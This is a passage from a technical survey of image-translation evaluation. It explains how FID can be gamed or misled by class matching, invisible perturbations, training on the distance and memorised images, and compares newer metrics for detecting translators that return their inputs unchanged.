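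The table includes three artificial translators for comparison. The transfer scores are averages over both directions, and the overall score is the average of transfer and preservation.

| Translator | Quality | Transfer | Preservation | Overall | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Returns the guide | 96.0 | 100 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Returns a random target image | 96.0 | 39.8 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 18.4 |
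| DRIT++ | 87.8 | 37.1 | 53.3 | 45.2 | 12.8 |
| StarGAN v2 | 94.4 | 52.4 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 12.2 |

StarGAN v2 had the best overall score of the six real methods, but it only equalled a program that returns one of its two inputs. The separate scores for quality, transfer and preservation are more useful. Copying an input fails completely on quality and transfer, while an unrelated but realistic face does poorly on preservation. StarGAN v2 preserved shared attributes only slightly more often than a random image of the right sex would match them.

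StarGAN v2 transferred hair colour correctly in more than 80% of cases but smiles in only 22%. On computer-drawn shapes, it also changed the colour of the object, which it should have kept. Bashkirova and colleagues found the same problem in other translators that adjust features by the same amount across the whole image. These methods changed colour and texture and preserved position, whatever the training images showed.

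The tests depend on labels, so they miss unlabelled features, and the classifier's mistakes affect their results. For the computer-drawn shapes, Bashkirova and colleagues also asked people whether pairs of images had the same attributes. Fewer than 10% of the answers were wrong, and the methods showed the same strengths and weaknesses as in the automatic test.

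## Lower FID without better pictures

Even for generators that make images from noise, researchers have lowered FID sharply without making the pictures look better. Most of their methods can also be used with image translators.

### Seat belts and bow ties

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) examined which parts of an image affect FID most. They added one image to the statistics of 49,999 generated images and calculated how strongly FID responded to each part of it. In FFHQ portraits, the most influential areas were usually outside the face.

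ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception-v3 has to assign a portrait to some other class, such as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard". The area of the portrait that influenced the FID was usually where that object would be. Pictures of cats gave more sensible results because ImageNet includes several kinds of cat, although a washbasin in the background could still affect the FID.

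FID's 2,048 features are the network's last step before its class scores, and each class score is a weighted sum of those features plus a constant. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the distance using the class scores instead of the features, the result tracked ordinary FID almost exactly across saved versions of the StyleGAN2 generator.

This suggests a way to lower FID without changing a single picture. Suppose 30% of real portraits show a bow tie, but only 10% of generated ones do. A feature that equals 1 for a bow tie and 0 otherwise then adds

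(0.3 − 0.1)² + (√0.21 − √0.09)² ≈ 0.065

to the distance. If the developer draws the bow-tie portraits three times as often and the others 0.78 times as often, the shares match and this part of the distance disappears.

In their first test, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected generated images so that each ImageNet class appeared as often as it did among the real images. FID fell by 8% to 11% on five collections. They then generated 250,000 candidates (25,000 for the dogs, where they had fewer real images), gave each a weight, and adjusted the weights to make the FID of the weighted set as low as possible. They drew 50,000 images at random, using the weights as probabilities.

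| Collection | FID, random images | FID, selected images | Change in FID | Change with CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% | −4.3% |
| LSUN cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63.0% | −10.7% |
| LSUN cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −62.7% | −5.4% |
| LSUN places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72.3% | −11.1% |
| AFHQ dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42.2% | −4.9% |

FID fell by two thirds without an obvious improvement in the pictures, although a drop that large from a new generator would count as a major advance and should be visible to anyone. Among the faces, the 10% of images with the highest weights and the 10% with the lowest contained about the same proportion of visibly flawed pictures. The distance in CLIP features, which do not come from ImageNet classes, fell much less. The selected images may be slightly better, but most of the drop in FID has some other cause. KID fell by 87% to 96%, although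 the selection did not target it, so using KID instead does not avoid the problem.

A generator can also reach a lower FID by accident, without making better pictures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator includes a network trained on ImageNet, with a version of StyleGAN2 that had a similar FID and produced similarly varied faces. Projected FastGAN's faces were more distorted, and StyleGAN2 had a lower CLIP distance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that the discriminator passed on information about ImageNet classes, which the generator learned to reproduce. Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FID*, also report systematic blind spots when they compared FID with human judgments of generated faces.

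Among translators, PRISM may benefit in a similar way, because its training also uses Inception features.

A translator can also match the ImageNet classes by leaving parts of the picture unchanged. If seat belts, collars and washbasins are about as common in the source photographs as in the target ones, an unchanged background already has the right statistics, whereas a translator that redraws the whole picture has to reproduce them.

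FID even depends on the version of Inception-v3. The same StyleGAN2 faces had an FID of 5.30 with the TensorFlow version and 3.69 with the PyTorch version, which has different weights.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues do not recommend abandoning FID. They consider large values a reliable sign of failed training, and think that improvements from tuning a single model usually correspond to better pictures. They see FID as unreliable mainly for comparing different designs or training methods. This advice puts too much trust in FID for translators. In Kaneko and Harada's experiments with wrong labels, FID kept improving within a single training run while translation accuracy fell.

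### Changes too small to see

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, altered photographs by amounts too small for people to notice. For each ImageNet photograph, a program searched for the change that moved its Inception features furthest from their original values, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

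The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but the FID between the two sets was 7,929. With a limit of 0.005, it was still 3,013. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the FIDs were 473 and 142.

Alfarra and colleagues also started with random noise and adjusted each image until its features resembled those of a particular photograph. The results still looked like noise to a person, yet their FID was 1.05 on ImageNet and 9.94 on CIFAR-10. The reference set presumably contained the photographs they matched, which would give these images the advantage that copies of reference photographs have over new ones.

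A translator could exploit both effects. It could take photographs of cats and search for faint changes that give them the Inception features of dogs. The outputs would still show cats, but they might have a very low FID against real dogs. PSNR would not reveal the problem, because changing each pixel by at most 0.01 guarantees a PSNR of at least 40 decibels. The male-to-female translators described earlier score about 20, so this translator would appear exceptionally faithful.

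A person looking at the output would notice the cat at once. Ordinary training is not designed to find such changes, but it can favor them when a translator learns directly from Inception features. When Alfarra and colleagues replaced Inception-v3 with a version trained to resist small changes, the distance became harder to manipulate.

They also found that FID did not match visual quality even without hidden changes. StyleGAN2 has a setting called truncation, which moves each image towards the average one and makes the pictures cleaner but less varied. At a setting of 0.7, the images had the fewest artefacts but the worst FID, 21.81. FID was 2.65 without truncation, at 1.0, and 9.31 at 1.3, which pushes images away from the average.

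FID should penalise a loss of variety, so this is not simply a mistake. But because FID is a single number, readers cannot tell from it whether a generator has lost variety or quality. A translator that stays close to its inputs avoids the penalty because the inputs supply the variety.

### Training on the distance itself

Most developers use FID only to evaluate a finished generator, but *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fréchet distance as the training loss.

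The main obstacle is the number of images. A stable FID needs tens of thousands, but a training step usually handles about a thousand at most. Calculating how each of 50,000 images should change at every step would take far too much computing power. Yang and colleagues therefore keep running averages of the feature statistics:

1. The generator makes a batch of 1,024 images, and a fixed network such as Inception-v3 extracts their features.
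2. The program updates the mean, m, and the average products of pairs of features, S:

   m(new) = 0.999 m(old) + 0.001 m(batch)

   S(new) = 0.999 S(old) + 0.001 S(batch)

3. It obtains the covariance as C = S − m mᵀ and computes the Fréchet distance to the stored mean and covariance of the real training images.
4. It adjusts the generator to reduce this distance. The old averages count as constants, so only the current batch needs the expensive calculation.

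This new training stage is applied to generators that have already had ordinary training, and it uses only the mean and covariance of the real images. A small generator called pMF-B started with an FID of 3.31. Its FID worsened to 3.84 when the stage used statistics from the current batch alone, and improved to 0.81 when it used running averages.

ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which are separate from the training set, have an FID of 1.68 against the training images. Several generators had already scored lower, including BAR-L at 1.01 and RAE-XL at 1.16. Training on the Fréchet distance brought the largest generators down to 0.72. If FID measured realism reliably at this level, these generators' pictures would be more realistic than real photographs.

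To check this, Yang and colleagues computed Fréchet distances in the features of six networks. The raw distances are on very different scales. The validation photographs are 56.87 from the training images in one network's features and 0.04 in another's. They therefore divide each generator's distance by that of the validation photographs:

ratio = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

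A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as far from the training set as real validation photographs are, and 2 means they are twice as far. The overall score is the average of the six ratios.

The networks are Inception-v3, DINOv2, CLIP, ConvNeXt-v2 (a newer convolutional network), MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of images) and SigLIP2 (trained to match images with text). In the table, "three networks" means training on the distances in Inception-v3, SigLIP2 and MAE features together.

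| Images | FID | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-v2 | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 3.29 | 4.20 | 6.60 | 5.98 | 3.57 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 2.11 | 3.30 | 3.79 | 7.87 | 3.26 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 1.18 | 2.52 | 4.28 | 5.65 | 11.91 | 20.40 | 7.66 |
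| JiT-H, trained on Inception distance | 0.72 | 0.43 | 1.92 | 5.39 | 13.21 | 20.70 | 19.44 | 10.18 |
| JiT-H, trained on three networks | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 2.10 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 10.37 | 2.65 |
| pMF-H | 2.29 | 1.37 | 1.15 | 5.43 | 6.25 | 15.33 | 11.68 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H, trained on Inception distance | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 3.58 | 3.42 | 10.81 | 10.27 | 4.86 |
| pMF-H, trained on three networks | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 1.74 | 0.35 | 2.46 | 5.77 | 1.89 |

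In Inception features, images from BAR-L and RAE-XL are closer to the training set than the validation photographs are, but in the features of DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP they are two to eight times as far from it as those photographs. Training JiT-H on the Inception distance improved its FID from 1.97 to 0.72, while the average ratio of its distance to that of the validation photographs worsened from 7.66 to 10.18. This comparison also includes a change in the number of steps used to generate an image, from 50 in the original JiT-H to one in the retrained model.

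The pMF-H generator already worked in one step, and training it on the Inception distance improved its ratio for all six networks. A lower FID can therefore come with a real improvement, though one much smaller than the drop in FID.

The average ratio can also make a generator look better than it is. After training on three networks, pMF-H had a ratio of 0.35 in MAE features, apparently much better than real photographs. In CLIP features, which played no part in that training, its ratio was 5.77. This was about half the 11.68 it had before this training, so the training also improved a distance it did not target.

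FID sometimes moves in the opposite direction to picture quality. When Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B only on SigLIP2 features, its FID worsened from 3.31 to 7.71, but its average ratio fell from 13.70 to 5.85 and its objects had better structure. In a stress test, they optimised pMF-B for Inception-based scores at 100 times the usual learning rate. Its FID fell to 2.09, but its average ratio rose to 50.66 and the pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

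Seventeen people also cast 2,929 votes comparing grids of images without knowing where the images came from. They preferred the generators trained on three networks to the original versions, but still preferred real photographs to the best generator. This last preference agrees with the average ratio and contradicts FID.

The same caution applies to StarGAN v2, whose translated faces also scored better than real ones. Small leads also need caution because, as Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) point out in *The FID Lottery*, most papers report one FID from one trained model and one random seed for sampling.

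A developer could train a translator to minimize the Fréchet distance on source photographs, with the target domain's statistics as the reference. The loss would fail to detect the same errors as FID, so a translator that swapped 3s and 7s could still reach the minimum.

### Copying the reference images

Evaluators often use the training images as the reference set. A generator that memorises and returns those images can therefore have a very low FID without creating anything new.

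*On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Raffel and Lin, 2021) analysed a contest in which many participants did this on purpose. According to the organisers' account, *Dog Image Generation Competition on Kaggle*, the contest was held in July 2019 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The 924 teams received 20,579 photographs of dogs and had to submit programs that generated 10,000 new ones, each 64 by 64 pixels. Each program could run for up to nine hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. The top five teams each won $2,000.

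The organisers expected cheating, so they ranked entries by a modified score, the memorisation-informed FID (MiFID). It starts from the memorisation distance, s. For each generated image, the program finds the most similar training image and calculates 1 − |cos|, where cos is the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. The average over all generated images is s, and it is 0 if every image is an exact copy. The score is then

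MiFID = FID / (s + ε) if s is below a threshold τ

MiFID = FID otherwise

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With τ = 0.1, for example, a set with an FID of 5 and an s of 0.05 would have a MiFID of about 100. A set with an FID of 20 and an s of 0.2 would keep its 20 and rank higher.

The public leaderboard used Inception-v3 features, and the final ranking used a different network, NASNet, with additional photographs of dogs. The organisers chose the final threshold after the contest closed, when they could see which value best separated memorising entries from the others. They also read the code of high-ranking entries and let participants appeal penalties.

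Bai and colleagues labelled the top 1,000 entries by hand and found that the programs with the lowest FIDs had memorised training images. Some participants submitted training photographs, either unchanged or cropped and blended. Others disguised the copying. Some used a "memorisation GAN", in which the discriminator first learned to recognise only the training images and the generator then learned to reproduce them one by one. Others fed the training photographs to an autoencoder and submitted the rebuilt images. Such an autoencoder is very close to a copying generator, except that its inputs already belong to the target domain.

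Among 500 legitimate entries, the correlation between FID and memorisation distance was above 0.95, so entries with lower FIDs tended to produce images closer to the training photographs. Some correlation is natural, because a realistic dog resembles other dogs more than a blob does. But the correlation remained high among the best 100 entries, whose quality people could barely tell apart. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary generators memorise unintentionally.

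The choice of feature network also changed the ranking. FIDs from Inception-v3 and NASNet had a rank correlation of 0.93 across all the final entries, but the 500 legitimate entries moved by an average of about 95 places between the two rankings, and only one was in the top five of both.

### Copying a Monet and copying a photograph

MiFID penalises a translator that memorises its training set, but probably not one that copies its input. Suppose the task is to turn photographs into paintings in the style of Monet. One program ignores the photograph and returns a Monet from its training set. Its FID can be close to 0, but its memorisation distance is also close to 0, so MiFID penalises it heavily. Another program returns the photograph unchanged, so its FID is the copy baseline. The photograph probably doesn't resemble any painting in the Monet collection closely enough to cross the threshold,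 so this program's MiFID is the same as its FID.

Evaluators could instead measure s against the input photographs, but this would also penalize translations that should stay close to their inputs, such as virtual staining. MiFID does detect unchanged inputs when the collection used to compute s includes them, as it would if an evaluator compared counterfactual explanations with their own originals.

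Kaggle's contest for turning photographs into Monets uses MiFID. The TorchMetrics documentation page *Memorization-Informed Frechet Inception Distance (MiFID)* defines this score as FID divided by a memorisation term. Lugo-Torres, Valdez-Rodríguez and Peralta-Rodríguez (2023) chose MiFID for their CycleGAN study because the contest had used it. Reinart (2025), a contest participant, set a goal of 60 or less on the leaderboard in the notebook *Kaggle Getting Started Competition*.

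The contest supplies 300 Monets and 7,038 photographs, and requires at least 7,000 images. With so few reference paintings, even new, genuine Monets would score well above 0.

*From Photos to Monet*, an account of another entry, describes a plain CycleGAN that made little noticeable change to the style even after 50 rounds of training. Its MiFID was 70.76, while a version with an added penalty for failing to match Monet's style scored 59.90. The version that changed the photographs more got the better score, as it should. But without the score of the untouched photographs, a reader cannot tell whether the plain CycleGAN achieved anything.

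A related task shows why that missing score is useful. *AttentionPainter* (2024) compares eight programs that redraw a picture with brush strokes. The reference set is real oil paintings in a realistic style from the online collection WikiArt. The original pictures had an FID of 179.58. Six of the eight programs scored worse, from 182.83 to 282.47, so submitting the original pictures would have given them a better FID. Only AttentionPainter, at 162.34, and a method called CNP, at 168.09, brought the pictures closer to the paintings by this measure.

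## Which newer metrics would notice an unchanged image

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to FID, mostly to compare generators that make images from noise. Some replace Inception-v3, others replace the Gaussian formula, and a few report several scores instead of one. A copying generator outputs the source images unchanged, so we can work out how each metric would score it from the metric's definition, even where nobody has run the test.

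### Other feature networks

The smallest change to FID is to apply the same Fréchet formula to DINOv2 features. Stein and colleagues proposed this in 2023, partly because Inception features match human judgments of image quality poorly. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues computed both distances for 32 ImageNet generators and variants in *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026). StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 had similar FIDs, 2.09 and 1.92, but their DINOv2 distances were 318.00 and 108.55. RAR-XL had the best FID of the three, 1.19, but its DINOv2 distance was 263.36, worse than DiT-XL/2's.

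If a generator copies its input, its DINOv2 score is the distance between the source and target images. Whether that score looks bad depends on the task. In the kidney study by Ho and colleagues, untranslated frozen sections scored almost the same as the translations that best supported diagnosis. DINOv2 distances also run much higher than FIDs, so an evaluator needs to compute a new copy baseline with DINOv2. Dividing the baseline by the distance between two sets of real target images, as in the six-network ratio described earlier, makes baselines from different networks easier to compare.

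Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared a dozen networks in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs*. They repeated the class-matching test of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues on StyleGAN2 faces. Selecting images to match classes lowered the Fréchet distance from 2.81 to 2.65 in Inception features but left it practically unchanged in CLIP features. They rejected the networks whose scores this selection could influence, removed some that duplicated others, and kept six.

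They also replaced the Fréchet distance with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The program makes a table K of the similarities between every pair of real images and a table L for every pair of generated ones. It centres both tables so that their rows and columns average zero, and computes

CKA = Σ K(i,j) L(i,j) / √(Σ K(i,j)² · Σ L(i,j)²)

A higher value is better, and the maximum is 1. The formula pairs image i of one set with image i of the other, so the result depends on the order of the images. If an evaluator compared inputs with outputs listed in the same order, a translator that copied its inputs unchanged would score 1. If the evaluator used unrelated target photographs in place of the inputs, the score would not show whether any particular cat had become a dog.

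CKA often gives the same ranking as FID. In conference slides by Yang and colleagues, the two measures rank six generators trained on ImageNet in the same order. The researchers also re-evaluated image translators and found that their system agreed with FID and human ratings in most cases, and with the human ratings more consistently than FID did. These results give little reason to expect CKA to penalise copying where FID does not. Agreement with human ratings may not help either, because participants in the main user study rated how photorealistic the images looked, and an unchanged photograph would score very well on that.

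### The Gaussian assumption and CMMD

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, replaced both the features and the formula. Their metric, CMMD, uses CLIP features because CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, compared with about one million for Inception-v3. It combines average similarities in the same way as KID, but with a Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−||x − y||² / (2 · 10²))

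They multiply the result by 1,000. With this kernel, unlike with FID, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

To show what FID can miss, *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* compares a single round cloud of points with four smaller clouds, centred at a distance λ to the right of, to the left of, above and below its centre. The four centres alone have a variance of λ²/2 along each axis. If the single cloud has variance s², each small cloud therefore needs a variance of s² − λ²/2 to keep the total variance the same. As the four clouds moved apart, the Fréchet distance stayed at 0 while the kernel distance rose to 244.9.

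The Inception features of real images are not normally distributed either. Jayasumana and colleagues ran three standard tests of normality on the features of 30,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and all three rejected it with p-values of practically zero. CLIP features also failed the tests, but the kernel distance doesn't require them to be normal.

FID's assumption that image features are normally distributed matters less if FID still ranks generators correctly, so "Rethinking FID" also compared its rankings with human judgment. The test used Muse, which generates an image from a text description by refining it repeatedly, and a version of Muse stopped early to make its images worse. Raters preferred the full version in 92.5% of comparisons and the shortened one in 6.9%. Lower scores are better on all three metrics tested. CMMD also ranked the full version higher,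 at 0.721 against 0.951, but FID ranked the shortened version higher, at 18.42 against 21.40, and so did KID.

For a copying generator, CMMD's advantage comes mainly from CLIP. In the tests by Kabra and Balakrishnan, CLIP features responded to every facial attribute, including frowns, so leaving out a frown should cost more in CMMD than in FID. The kernel probably contributes less. If the program first scales each CLIP feature list to length 1, a common step, no two lists are more than 2 apart and the exponent never falls below −0.02. The kernel is then almost linear in the squared distance, and CMMD before multiplication is close to

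||m1 − m2||² / 100

where m1 and m2 are the average CLIP features of the two sets. The small published scores fit this estimate. In that case CMMD mostly compares averages, despite its theoretical ability to detect any difference.

CLIP can also place the wrong kind of image closer to the target than a poor image of the right kind. Nishankar and colleagues compared real brain scans with synthetic brain scans from a weak generator and with synthetic CT scans of the chest. CMMD was 0.737 for the synthetic brain scans and 0.664 for the chest scans. A translator that returned chest scans when asked for brain scans would therefore have scored better on CMMD than the weak generator. FID ranked the two sets in the expected order, with 173.4 for the brain scans and 319.9 for the chest scans. The comparison covers only one pair of synthetic sets, and the synthetic brain scans also had a different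 type of MR contrast from the real ones.

### Noise that beats photographs

*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) describes 512 images that a program adjusted, starting from random noise, until their Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, lower than the 58.6 scored by 512 new photographs. Unlike the noise images of Alfarra and colleagues, these did not have to resemble particular photographs in feature space. Chen also proves that for any distribution with some variance, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, so an FID of 0 does not guarantee that two distributions are equal.

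Chen's alternative, ZID, adds up the similarities between individual images, separately for the real set and the generated set. It then shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times and recalculates both totals each time. If both original totals are higher than the shuffled ones, the two sets occupy different regions of feature space. If one is higher and the other lower, the sets differ in spread, and the one with the lower total is more varied. ZID combines six comparisons of this kind into a score and a p-value. The noise images scored 17.2 and the new photographs 0.86, and none of 499 shuffles of the noise comparison scored as high as the original.

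With enough images, ZID would detect that copied cat images are not dogs. But it would also detect the flaws of almost any real translator, so a significant result alone wouldn't distinguish copying from translation. ZID's sign could help if a generator translated some cats and returned others unchanged, because a mixture of cats and dogs is usually more varied than dogs alone. If the reference set pooled cats and dogs and the inputs came from the same mixture, copies would pass the test as readily as Chen's new photographs, which had a p-value of 0.328.

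*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps Inception features but drops the covariance. Its metric, the Monge Inception Distance, measures each image's position along a random direction in feature space. It sorts the positions within each set, pairs them in order across the two sets and averages the squared differences. It then averages the results over up to 1,000 directions and multiplies by three times the number of features. If two sets differ only in their average features, the distance is three times their FID.

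Berthet and colleagues found that MIND could separate real from generated images with 5,000 of each, while FID needed more than 10,000. They also tried to fool the metrics with 4,096 copies of one picture. They changed each copy invisibly to bring the set's mean and covariance close to those of real images. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value, a Gaussian-kernel distance to 12.2%, and MIND to 31.1%.

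MIND is therefore harder to game and better suited to small test sets. But Berthet and colleagues designed it to stand in for FID during training, so copied images will tend to score well on both or badly on both. *APEX* (Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of distance to CLIP and DINOv2 features, which could separate copies from the target more clearly.

### Separate scores for realism and variety

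A single distance doesn't show whether a generator makes poor images or too few kinds of image, so precision and recall measure the two problems separately. Both use balls in feature space. The ball around each real image reaches as far as its k-th nearest real neighbour, and precision is the share of generated images inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images. Two later scores use only the balls around real images. Density counts how many of these balls contain each generated image, and coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated image.

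These scores can penalise copying less than FID does. In the earlier cat-and-dog example with a single snout feature and very many images, the size of the balls adapts to how closely the images lie together, so precision, recall and density are almost the same for copied cats as for perfect translations. Coverage is lower for copied cats, at about 0.83, because many balls around dogs with high snout values contain no cats. For a perfect translation, each of a dog's five nearest neighbours is equally likely to be real or generated. With k = 5, the dog's ball contains no generated images only if all five are real, which has a probability of 1/32, so coverage is about 0.97. In a real test with thousands of features and few images, copying would probably lower precision too.

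Vashist and colleagues object that the balls can be too large. They added increasing amounts of noise to 5,000 photographs and compared them with the undamaged versions. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 even when the damage was easy to see. But the reference set contained each picture's original, which gives the same advantage as in the evaluations of counterfactual explanations. When they compared 10,000 real ImageNet photographs with another 10,000, using smaller balls and different features, precision was only 0.51. A generator that copied its inputs would score exactly 1 if those inputs belonged to the reference set.

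Their alternative, the Chamfer distance, measures how far each image is from its nearest neighbour in the other set:

Chamfer-Fidelity = average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one

Chamfer-Coverage = average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one

Lower is better for both. In the damage test, Chamfer-Fidelity rose steadily from 31.38 to 34.96. It also differed between the two generators with similar FIDs, at 58.00 for DiT-XL/2 and 76.17 for StyleGAN-XL.

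If the reference set contains only dogs, an unchanged cat's distance from the most similar dog counts toward Chamfer-Fidelity. An evaluator can sort the outputs by this distance and look at the worst ones, where unchanged cats should appear if most of the others have become convincing dogs. FID does not score individual images, so it cannot rank them. If the reference set includes the input photographs, copying them gives a Chamfer-Fidelity of 0, the best possible score.

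M3-Score, the radiology metric by Nishankar and colleagues, adds a memorisation rate to detect near-copies of reference images. This is the share of generated images that lie closer to a real image than a typical real image lies to its nearest neighbour. The metric uses features from three depths of RadioDINO, a network trained without labels on about 1.35 million medical images. Its fidelity score is a Gaussian-kernel distance, and its coverage score uses nearest-neighbour balls with k = 5.

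Nishankar and colleagues tested the three scores by replacing part of a generated set of brain scans with real scans that they had altered almost imperceptibly:

| Share replaced by near-copies | Memorisation rate | Fidelity distance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | 0.073 | 0.384 |
| 10% | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.674 |
| 30% | 0.308 | 0.035 | 0.906 |
| 50% | 0.506 | 0.017 | 0.982 |

The fidelity distance and coverage both improved as the share of near-copies grew, and only the memorisation rate detected the copies. The memorisation rate would also detect a translator that returned its inputs unchanged if those inputs were in the reference set. If the inputs came from other patients, the rate would be about 0.5 with a pooled reference set, the same as for any new real scans, and probably close to 0 with a reference set of target images only. Calculating the rate against the source images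 would have the same drawback as calculating MiFID against them.

M3-Score's features could still help with medical translation. When Nishankar and colleagues added noise to tumours and to equally large areas of healthy tissue, M3-Score responded 1.4 to 1.8 times as strongly to noise in the tumours. A kernel distance on Inception features responded about equally to both. But M3-Score did not respond to low levels of noise, and none of the metrics responded much more strongly to erasing a tumour than to erasing healthy tissue.

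### Splitting FID by direction

FID combines differences in every feature into one number, so a failure to change the species and a blurred coat both contribute to it. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) divides that number among directions in feature space. Given a direction that represents the trait a translator was supposed to change, this method could show how much of the translator's FID comes from differences in that trait.

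The Fréchet distance measures the cheapest way of moving one Gaussian cloud onto another. Each point x in the reference cloud moves to a point T(x) in the generated cloud, and FID is the average squared length of these moves. A direction w is a list of 2,048 numbers with length 1. The directional distance counts only the part of each move that runs along w:

FD(w) = average of (w · (x − T(x)))²

For any 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, these distances add up exactly to FID. In terms of the means and covariances of the generated set (m1, C1) and the reference set (m2, C2),

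FD(w) = (w · (m2 − m1))² + wᵀ(I − A) C2 (I − A)w

where I is the identity matrix and A is the matrix that reshapes the reference cloud into the generated one. The first part is the squared gap between the averages along w, and the second is the cost of matching the spread.

Lee and Kim used this to explain conflicting scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes images from text. With more denoising steps, its images scored better on ImageReward, a network trained to predict human preferences, but worse on FID against COCO. At 50 steps, FID was 14.6, and a single direction accounted for 24.0% of it, while the next two accounted for 3.8% and 2.5%.

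To find out what these directions meant, the researchers wrote pairs of opposite descriptions for 24 concepts, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. For each concept, they used CLIP to find the 10% of reference photographs closest to each description, then took the difference between the two groups' average Inception features as the concept's direction. The most important direction in FID was mainly a mixture of these concept directions, dominated by simplicity of composition. Stable Diffusion's images were simpler than COCO's, and extra steps made them simpler still. This mixed direction accounted for two thirds of the rise in FID. Calling it "simplicity" is only approximate, since the simplicity direction alone accounted for about two fifths.

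The effect also depends on the reference set. Extra steps moved the average generated image away from COCO but towards two collections of faces, and FID improved for those collections. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) likewise found that FID follows quality better when the reference images are concentrated than when they are dispersed.

An obvious omission can account for little of the Fréchet distance. Lee and Kim also studied a generator of protein structures that made too few beta sheets, flat arrangements found in many natural proteins, and 58% of its structures had none. Yet the direction that separates structures rich in beta sheets from those rich in helices accounted for only 5.5% of the distance, while a direction that tracks how regular the structures were accounted for 66%. A missing frown or pair of glasses could likewise account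 for little of a face translator's FID.

For translation, the natural choice of w is the direction from the average source image to the average target image. In the earlier example with strong artefacts, this is the snout direction, and the artefacts affect only the texture direction:

| Generator | Snout direction | Texture direction | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the input | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
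| Makes one fifth of the change | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Makes the full change | 0.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Unlike FID, the snout direction ranks the generators by how much of the requested change they made. The texture direction shows a different problem, artefacts in the full translation.

The averages alone can also give the amount of change directly. If m0 is the average of the source images,

progress = w · (m1 − m0) / w · (m2 − m0)

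This score is 0 if the translator copies its input, 0.2 if it makes one fifth of the change, 1 if it makes the full change and more than 1 if it exaggerates the change. Estimating the score takes far fewer images than estimating the covariance. With 500 images, each average along w has a standard error of about 0.045 standard deviations, provided that the evaluator chose w using other photographs.

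This calculation doesn't require anyone to label the outputs, but the result depends on w. If the dogs in a collection are mostly outdoors and the cats mostly indoors, the direction from cats to dogs includes grass and sky, and a translator could move an image's features along w by changing the background. Choosing labelled photographs with similar backgrounds would reduce the problem. For an attribute such as a frown, an evaluator could compare frowning and neutral faces from the same collection, though a network that barely responds to frowns would still give an unreliable direction. Changes too small to see could also move the features along w.

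The directional distance can be above zero even when the outputs are correct along that direction. In the earlier example, two features correlate at +0.8 among real images and −0.8 among generated ones. Each feature accounts for half of the distance of 1.6, even though its own distribution is exactly right. Lee and Kim therefore also report the averages and variances along each direction, and anyone evaluating translators should do the same.

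Progress is an average over all the outputs, so it can't distinguish a generator that turns half of the cats into perfect dogs and returns the other half unchanged from one that turns every cat halfway into a dog. Both have a progress of 0.5, and their directional distances are almost equal, at 0.264 and 0.25. A pooled reference set hides copying with these metrics, as it does with FID, so the evaluator has to measure each direction of translation separately.

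### The limit of comparing two sets

Except for CKA, which depends on image order, these metrics all compare an unordered set of outputs with an unordered set of reference images. They therefore treat copying as FID does, whichever network supplies the features. A translator that returns its inputs unchanged scores the distance between the input and reference collections, and a pooled reference set hides the copying.

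A better formula doesn't necessarily give copying a worse score if the metric still compares the outputs only with target images. In the snout-and-texture example, the two clouds of points are round and differ only in their averages. The Gaussian-kernel distance, MIND and the Chamfer distances treat all directions alike, so with enough images their values depend only on how far apart the averages are. That gap is 1 for copying and 2 for a full translation with strong artefacts, so all of these metrics would give copying the better score, just as FID does.

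A better feature network can reverse this ranking if it responds more strongly to the snout but no more strongly to the texture, because this increases the distance between the domains relative to the effect of the artefacts. But a set of flawless dog images unrelated to the inputs would still score well, because these metrics, unlike conditional FID, do not match each output with its own input.

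## Checks that expose a generator that changes too little

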